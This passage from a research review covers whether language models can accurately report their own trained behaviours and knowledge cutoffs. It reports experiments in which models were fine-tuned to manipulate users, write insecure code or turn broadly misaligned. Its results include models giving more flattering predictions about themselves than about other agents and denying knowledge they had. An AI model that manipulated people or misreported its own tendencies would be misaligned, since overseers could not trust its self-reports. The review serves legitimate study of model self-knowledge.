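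A question such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" gives the model no particular prompt to simulate. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to make risky choices and found that the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated this experiment and two others from Betley's paper, one in which the model learned to write insecure code and another in which it learned to manipulate someone into saying a particular word before the model said it.

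| Trained behaviour | Model | Replies that correctly described it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing risky options | Gemma 2 9B | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 82% |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | Gemma 2 27B | 72% |
| Getting the user to say "spring" | Gemma 2 27B | 68% |

Training a very small adapter in one layer or adding a single steering vector to the activations gave similar results. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* takes an earlier finding of this kind about risky choices as evidence that these self-reports come partly from an introspective mechanism.

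A simpler explanation is that the vector promotes the idea of risk wherever it is relevant. The model would then choose the risky lottery and also answer "risk" when asked what it prefers, without detecting anything about itself. As a control, researchers could ask the same model what another person or AI system prefers. If it answered "risk" there too, its self-description would be weaker evidence that it detects something about itself. Bozoukov and colleagues didn't include this control, but they found that a vector for risky choices made a model describe its code as insecure in only 18–22% of replies, so the vectors don't just make a model say bad things about itself.

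A model's risky behaviour and its statements about that behaviour can also have separate causes. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) found different steering directions for the two. Removing the directions associated with one left at least 92% of the measured steering effects on the other intact.

### Harmful fine-tuning and its reversal

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model behave harmfully on unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, caused this in three sizes of GPT-4.1 by training some models on 800 wrong trivia answers and others on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then tried to undo it by training the models on corrected versions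 of the same examples.

At each stage, an automatic judge scored the most harmful of the models' ten replies to each test prompt. The models also rated themselves on scales such as good or evil. The table gives averages over the three model sizes, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (most harmful).

| Training and measure | Original | After harmful training | After realignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia: measured harm | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
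| Trivia: self-assessment | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Code: measured harm | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Code: self-assessment | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Self-assessed harm rose and fell with measured harm, with a correlation of 0.79 across 15 models. But in the trivia models, realignment undid more than four fifths of the rise in self-assessed harm and less than half of the rise in measured harm. This gap came mainly from the two smaller models, which rated themselves as much improved but remained harmful. The largest trivia model's measured harm fell to 0.18.

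Some of the change may have little to do with self-knowledge. A model trained on wrong trivia answers may have learned to choose the wrong answer in general, and most people would expect "evil" to be the wrong answer for an AI assistant. Training on correct answers would then reverse the change. A general habit of answering wrongly would also help explain why self-assessments changed more in the trivia models than in the code models, but it doesn't explain why the code models' self-assessments changed at all, since their training contained no wrong answers to questions.

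In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on six harmful datasets and asked each model whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI system. They found that the result depends on the training data.

| Training data | Test prompts with a harmful reply in ten tries | Chose the misaligned description |
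|---|---|---|
| Bad financial, medical or sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The models trained on security and legal advice were as harmful as the others but always identified with the aligned system. Yet the three models that identified this way scored 0.28 to 0.41 on the kind of self-assessment that Vaugrante and colleagues used, compared with 0.04 for the original model. GPT-4.1 scored 0.36 after insecure-code training, which is in the same range, so it too might have chosen the aligned description.

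Weckauff and colleagues also asked models to pick out their own reply from a pair. The model trained on financial advice correctly picked 99% of its most harmful replies but scored at or below chance on its harmless ones. It may have been choosing whichever reply looked more harmful rather than recognising its own. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested recognition with news summaries, where harmfulness was less of a clue. After harmful fine-tuning, nearly all the models tested recognised their own summaries at about chance level.

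### Comparisons with AI agents in general

In these experiments, researchers had deliberately trained the behaviour into the models. *Strangers to Themselves* mainly tested tendencies that models already had. It measured 12 models on nine evaluations, covering behaviours such as giving in to pushback, misusing tools and lying under pressure. Each model then predicted how often it would show the behaviour in different situations. The table shows how well several kinds of prediction correlated with what the model did.

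| Basis for the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Description of the situation, asked about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation, asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| Exact test questions, asked about itself | 0.24 |
| Exact test questions, asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Exact test questions, other models' predictions about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

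Asking a model about itself was no better than asking it about AI agents in general, and it made the answers more flattering. Given only a description of the situation, models predicted harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points less often for themselves than for AI agents in general.

If models all behave alike, there is little for self-knowledge to add. The paper estimates how much of the variation in a model's behaviour is its own as

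1 − (*r*/*c*)²

where *r* is the correlation with other models' behaviour and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If *r* is 0.8 and *c* is 1, the share is 0.36. It ranged from about 0.04 for answering exam questions to about 0.97 for following policies as an agent. Self-reports were also weak where this share was large, so similarity between models can't fully explain the result.

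Training four models on records of their own behaviour improved their predictions of that behaviour. But the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before training. The predictions of Guo and colleagues' models tracked their current behaviour only when training penalised changes in behaviour.

Vaugrante and colleagues didn't ask the misaligned models about AI agents in general. If harmful training also made a model describe other AI systems as evil, and realignment reversed this, the changes in its self-assessments would be much weaker evidence of self-knowledge.

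### Predicting the effect of an edit

*Would this change your answer?* used unexpected behaviours that an AI investigator had found in ordinary conversations. In 26 of 30 replies, for example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the numbers that a short program would return. When the investigator renamed the program's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30. The researchers trained models on thousands of similar cases to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change their behaviour.

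The training worked on new conversations and on hints like those in Guo and colleagues' experiments, which the training data hadn't targeted. However, when Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B learned from both their own records and each other's, each predicted the other as accurately as the other predicted itself. The models had learned how language models respond to edits, and they showed no sign of privileged access.

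This test may have missed a small advantage, like the one Ashuach and colleagues found only on questions where models differed. A similar test here would use edits that change one model's behaviour but not the other's. Guo and colleagues didn't give an outside model records of the new behaviour, so their results don't contradict the finding.

### Following a rule without listing it

In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B to leave garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar out of recipes. Agarwal trained one to imitate recipes without these ingredients and rewarded the other for avoiding them. Neither version was told the rule.

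| Test on 100 new dishes | Untrained | Trained on recipes | Trained with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted all five ingredients | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Banned ingredients it listed as ones it would avoid (out of 5) | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Named at least one when asked what a chef would use | 93% | 36% | 14% |

The models learned to follow the rule but became less likely to list the ingredients they avoided. Adding 20 training examples that stated the full list did not change this score.

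The drop is weaker evidence of lost self-knowledge than it seems. The untrained model had no rule to report, so its score of 0.48 can't measure knowledge of one. The last row also suggests that training suppressed the ingredients' names everywhere, even in statements about other cooks. A model that avoids writing "butter" can't list butter among the ingredients it avoids. Agarwal could have prevented this problem by asking yes-or-no questions that named the ingredient.

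Agarwal argues that the model still has access to the rule, because its answers about which ingredients it would personally use predicted its recipes with 87.8% accuracy. But the published figures don't seem to come from a model that follows the rule. A model that omits all five ingredients from about 90% of recipes must omit garlic from at least that many, yet in this comparison garlic was missing from only 19%. The result may come from the untrained model. If so, it doesn't show that a trained model can predict what it avoids.

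### What could reconcile the results

Researchers have directly tested how question format affects self-reports. Weckauff and colleagues' insecure-code model rated itself as more misaligned on some questions but always chose the aligned description on another. In *Strangers to Themselves*, asking which of two situations was more likely to produce a behaviour raised the correlation from 0.04 to 0.22. Training models to predict their replies to single prompts improved those predictions but not their predictions of general tendencies.

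The paper suggests that a model can work out its reply to a prompt while processing it, but never computes how often it behaves a certain way across many situations. This would explain why Binder's and Guo's methods worked. It would also make "Do you know who wrote this book?" easier to answer accurately than "Which subjects do you know little about?" But it doesn't explain why fine-tuned models can sometimes describe their general tendencies.

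Model size matters in at least one such case. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained Qwen3 models to make choices for 100 fictitious characters. Each character had random preferences about five attributes, such as a washing machine's price and noise, and chose the option with the higher value of

*U* = Σ *p<sub>i</sub>z<sub>i</sub>*

where *z<sub>i</sub>* is an option's position on attribute *i*, from 0 to 1, and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the weight the character gives it. The models saw only the choices. Afterwards, Atkinson and colleagues asked them to state the weights and compared these with the weights implied by their choices.

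Models of all sizes, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, learned to choose well, but only the largest began to report the new preferences accurately. Its reports became accurate later than its choices did. In a separate training run of the 32-billion-parameter model, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences after 1,000 steps, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. A model tested too early would therefore seem unable to describe what it had learned.

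Size isn't the only cause, though. A 14-billion-parameter model that couldn't report its preferences after ordinary training became much better at it when the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. They suggest a model can report a preference only if training stores it early enough for later layers to put it into words. And in *Strangers to Themselves*, the self-reports of frontier models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were not detectably more accurate than those of smaller models.

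The evidence on familiar character types is indirect. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that a model trained to give harmful advice may take on the role of a malicious assistant, and such a character would call itself misaligned. The model could then give an accurate self-report without examining itself. This explanation fits the models trained on financial, medical and sports advice, but not the equally harmful ones trained on security and legal advice. Tagade and colleagues' results also count against a single coherent character. When asked "Who are you?" 100 times, most of their misaligned models gave many different answers and often failed to name their developer. The random preferences in Atkinson's study match no familiar type, so a model can report what it has learned without one, although the model in that study was describing fictitious characters rather than itself.

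None of these experiments isolates the effect of how broad the trained change is. A general taste for risk may be easier for a model to report than a ban on five ingredients, but the experiments also used different models, training data and questions. A fair test would train separate copies of one model to avoid butter, all dairy products or all animal products, using the same number of examples for each, and ask every copy the same questions.

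Tools that help models describe narrow behaviours don't settle whether self-reports are reliable. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains a small set of extra weights on many models with known behaviours, so that adding them to another fine-tuned model makes it state what it has learned. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that these adapters missed some of seven hidden behaviours and consistently reported wrong ones instead. Their own adapter detected all seven, but it required the data used to fine-tune the model.

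## What models say about their knowledge cutoff

When someone asks an assistant about a recent event, it may reply that its training data end before the event. This is a self-report about what the model knows, and it includes a date that researchers can check.

A model's "knowledge cutoff" can refer to three dates, which can differ. The declared cutoff is the one the developer publishes. The measured cutoff is the date around which the model's knowledge becomes sparse, which researchers estimate from its behaviour. The stated cutoff is the date the model gives when asked. If the stated cutoff tracked the model's knowledge, it would stay close to the measured one and move when training extended that knowledge.

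### What a declared date covers

Developers don't all mean the same thing by a cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that the date may refer only to pretraining data, and that user preferences collected later can leak in a small amount of newer information. Anthropic gives two dates for Claude Haiku 4.5, February 2025 for reliable knowledge and July 2025 for all its training data.

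The declared date can be too late or too early as a guide to what a model knows. Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, tested models' recall of dated financial outcomes and found that it ended up to eight months before the declared cutoff. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, found the opposite in GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI declares a cutoff of 16 February 2026, but the model's accuracy on monthly financial questions didn't reach its lower level until June. (When they resampled the questions, most estimates fell between March and June.)

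### Measuring where knowledge ends

An early method used perplexity. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. They averaged each model's perplexity over the articles for each month, leaving out extreme values, and took the lowest point as the effective cutoff:

*t*<sub>effective</sub> = argmin<sub>*t*</sub> (average perplexity of the articles as they stood in month *t*)

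Pythia and two other models trained on a dataset called the Pile had their lowest perplexity on text from March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that dataset. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, yet its perplexity was lowest on text from 2019. New web crawls contained many old copies of Wikipedia articles, and the software that removes duplicates missed copies with small differences.

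This method finds the version of a text that best fits the model, not the latest event the model can answer questions about. A model trained on ten copies of an article's 2019 version and one copy of its 2023 version could have an effective cutoff of 2019 and still answer questions about 2022.

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models about events instead. They selected 1,713 questions from news published between 2021 and 2025, about seven a week, with answers that were hard to predict, such as the date of an actor's death. Another model scored each response from 0 to 2. An algorithm then divided the timeline into periods with similar scores, penalizing each extra division so that boundaries mark sudden changes in accuracy.

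The prompt told models to write "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, and such replies score badly. A drop in the score can therefore mean that a model lacks the knowledge or that it has the knowledge but declines to use it. If a developer trained a model to decline questions about anything after its declared cutoff, the benchmark would seem to confirm that date. Pęzik and colleagues also tracked refusals, but, as with unlearning, distinguishing missing knowledge from withheld knowledge requires questions with no option to abstain, like those in *FinCutBench*.

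### Stated dates that are years too early

The table compares the three dates for six models. The stated and measured dates come from *LLMLagBench*. If a model has two measured dates, its accuracy dropped twice.

| Model | Declared | Stated | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | June 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| GPT-4o mini | October 2023 | October 2021 | February and September 2023 |
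| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 |

*LLMLagBench* lists a declared cutoff of July 2024 for GPT-OSS-120B, but OpenAI's *gpt oss* model card gives June 2024, and its *gpt oss 120b* developer page gives 1 June. The model's self-reported cutoff was 33 months earlier than OpenAI's June date and two years earlier than the measured cutoff.

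The measured date is uncertain. GPT-OSS-120B's average score fell from 0.72 to 0.19 at a boundary on 3 September 2023, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two Llama models have a boundary on the same day, and more than a dozen models from nine developers have one in February 2023. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that multiple boundaries reflect different stages of training. Nine developers seem unlikely to have stopped collecting data in the same month, so some boundaries may instead come from changes in the difficulty of the questions or in the web text that all developers use. GPT-OSS-120B's stated date is still clearly too early, because the algorithm found no drop in its scores around September 2021.

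Of the 34 models with a measured date, at least ten stated a cutoff a year or more before their last drop in accuracy, and none stated one a year or more after it.

GPT-OSS-120B also didn't act on the date it stated. It refused only 5.9% of questions about events from January 2021 to September 2023, although roughly three quarters of that period came after its stated cutoff. It refused 32% of questions about later events and attempted the rest, even though it could rarely answer them. Grok-4's refusals rose from 6.5% to 77% around its measured cutoff, more than a year after the date it stated. Its refusals may have tracked what it knew, or it may have learned a fixed rule based on its declared cutoff, which was very close to the measured one.

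### Claims to know individual facts

A model can also be wrong about what it knows on either side of its cutoff. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,226 US financial facts, including inflation figures and share prices, dated from 1999 to 2026. One prompt asked only for the value. Another paired each possible value with a statement that the model knew it or was guessing.

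They counted a model's knowledge as ending in the last quarter in which its accuracy stayed above the midpoint between chance (about 27%) and its accuracy for 2015–2020. They excluded numerical questions that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. They counted its claims as ending when it claimed to know less than half as often as it did for 2015–2020.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Knowledge ended | Claims ended |
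|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | October 2024 | Third quarter of 2024 | Third quarter of 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | July 2024 | Third quarter of 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2024 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | First quarter of 2023 | Second quarter of 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | Second quarter of 2021 | First quarter of 2023 |

Llama's knowledge of these facts ended about two years earlier than its knowledge of news events in *LLMLagBench*, so no single date describes what it knows. It also kept claiming to know the values for seven quarters after its accuracy fell. That would make sense if its claims depended partly on the date in the question rather than on whether it could recall the value.

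GPT-5's dates agree almost perfectly, but its claims about whether it knew individual facts were unreliable. It denied knowing 46% of the facts from before its knowledge ended, yet chose the right value for 75% of those. Some of these denials may be reasonable, because a model can recognise an exact share price among four options without being able to recall it. Telling GPT-5 to answer as if it were an earlier date reduced the share of facts it claimed to know from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy hardly changed (76% to 75%). The model may have been playing the role it was given, but a user who took the denials literally would badly underestimate what it knew.

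### Where a stated date could come from

Training doesn't automatically give a model a record of when its data end. The model could learn a date from text about AI systems, but much of that text describes earlier models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the model family behind the first version of ChatGPT, had a declared cutoff of September 2021, and people have posted many of ChatGPT's replies online. GPT-OSS-120B, the smaller GPT-OSS-20B and OpenChat 3.5 all gave the same month as their cutoff, and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave it as one of two dates. All four knew about later events. The shared date suggests that they learned it from text by or about the older model, either on the web or in fine-tuning examples that an older model wrote. Pęzik and colleagues instead suggest that OpenAI may have trained GPT-OSS-120B to be very cautious about what it knows, or that the model is poor at assessing itself.

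A developer can also teach a model its declared cutoff through fine-tuning examples or put it in the system prompt. This could explain why Llama 3.3 stated the declared date exactly, even though its knowledge became sparser before then. A stated cutoff that matches the declared one is therefore weak evidence that the model can tell what it knows.

### Which year a model treats as current

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, August 2026) examined how training produces a closely related self-report, the current year. The researchers asked models for the year directly, using ten different prompts. They also gave models the words "In [year] there" and checked whether the next word was more likely to be a past-tense verb, such as "was", or a present or future one, such as "is" or "will". The first year for which the past tense was less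 likely is the model's implied current year.

Across 13 base models, this tense-based year differed from the pretraining cutoff by an average of 0.85 years, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method. The table covers pretraining and fine-tuning for two versions of OLMo 2, whose developers publish the training data.

| Training stage | Year from verb tense (1B / 7B) | Stated year (1B / 7B) |
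|---|---|---|
| First stage of pretraining | 2021 / 2022 | 2015 / 2016 |
| Second stage of pretraining | 2023 / 2024 | 2011 / 2016 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Little change | 2023 / 2023 |

Before fine-tuning, the cutoff year that the models stated varied widely between prompts, with a standard deviation of 15 years in the smaller model after the second stage. After fine-tuning, every prompt produced 2023, which was also the most common year in the fine-tuning data. The most common years in the pretraining data were 2008 and 2010, because people keep writing about the past, so a model that guessed its cutoff from how often it had seen each year would give a date much too early.

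To test whether the fine-tuning examples determine the stated year, van Adrichem and colleagues changed the years in them. When they added 200 to every year, the 1-billion-parameter model gave the current year as 2223, but its verb tenses still implied 2022. Forward shifts of up to 35 years also moved the year implied by its tenses, but backward shifts left it at 2020. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model consistently gave 2021. Fine-tuning therefore seems to make a model's answer consistent, and the dates in the examples largely determine what that answer is.

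Prompts mostly changed only the year the model stated. In a version fine-tuned with the year in its system prompt, changing that year made the model state the target year for 94.6% of 351 target years, but the year implied by its verb tenses matched the target for only 1.7%. Editing the weights could change either the stated year or the implied year, but not both at once.

The models' knowledge of events suggested yet another date. When asked about recurring events, such as which city hosted the latest Winter Olympics, the base models gave an answer that was current at their cutoff 4% of the time and an outdated one 81% of the time. The fine-tuned models gave a current answer 25% of the time and refused 54% of the questions. A model can therefore correctly state that it is 2023 and still name the host of the 2018 Games as the most recent.

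### Whether new knowledge would move the stated cutoff

Continued pretraining, which resumes next-token training on newer text, would directly test whether a model's stated cutoff tracks its knowledge. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on web pages collected after the models' declared cutoffs. Five of the six got better at answering questions about news from after the cutoff, and the gains survived supervised fine-tuning in the two models that the team then turned into assistants. But the study focused on knowledge and general ability, and no published study appears to have measured whether continued pretraining changes the cutoff a model states.

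In OLMo 2, the second stage of pretraining moved the tense-based year forward by two years, but the stated year didn't move forward in either model. These were base models, though, and their stated years were unstable. *LLMLagBench* includes a Polish model made by continuing the pretraining of Mistral Small 3.2. The original refused nearly all questions about 2025. The Polish model refused fewer questions about events after its cutoff, but earned full marks on only 7.9% of them. Its refusals seem to have changed more than its knowledge, perhaps because its fine-tuning also differed.

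A proper test would start with several copies of one base model and give each the same amount of further training. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the stated cutoff.

| Further training | If the date tracks knowledge | If it comes from text about AI | If it comes from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent events, with all mentions of AI cutoffs removed | Moves later | Stays | Stays |
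| Older events, plus text giving later cutoffs for AI models | Stays | Moves later | Stays |
| Older events, then fine-tuning examples that give a later cutoff | Stays | Stays | Moves later |

Except for the examples in the last row, all the copies should have the same fine-tuning data, with no dates in it. Öncel and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Tulu 3, the same collection that van Adrichem and colleagues used. Its examples led OLMo 2 to give 2023 as the current year. A model fine-tuned on that data might keep stating a 2023 cutoff however much it had learned about 2025.

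The researchers would ask each copy for its cutoff in many wordings and test it on events from each month, with and without permission to answer "I don't know". The training would also have to add more knowledge than it did in Öncel's study, where the average gain on recent news was 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a copy learned that little, an unchanged stated cutoff might be accurate.
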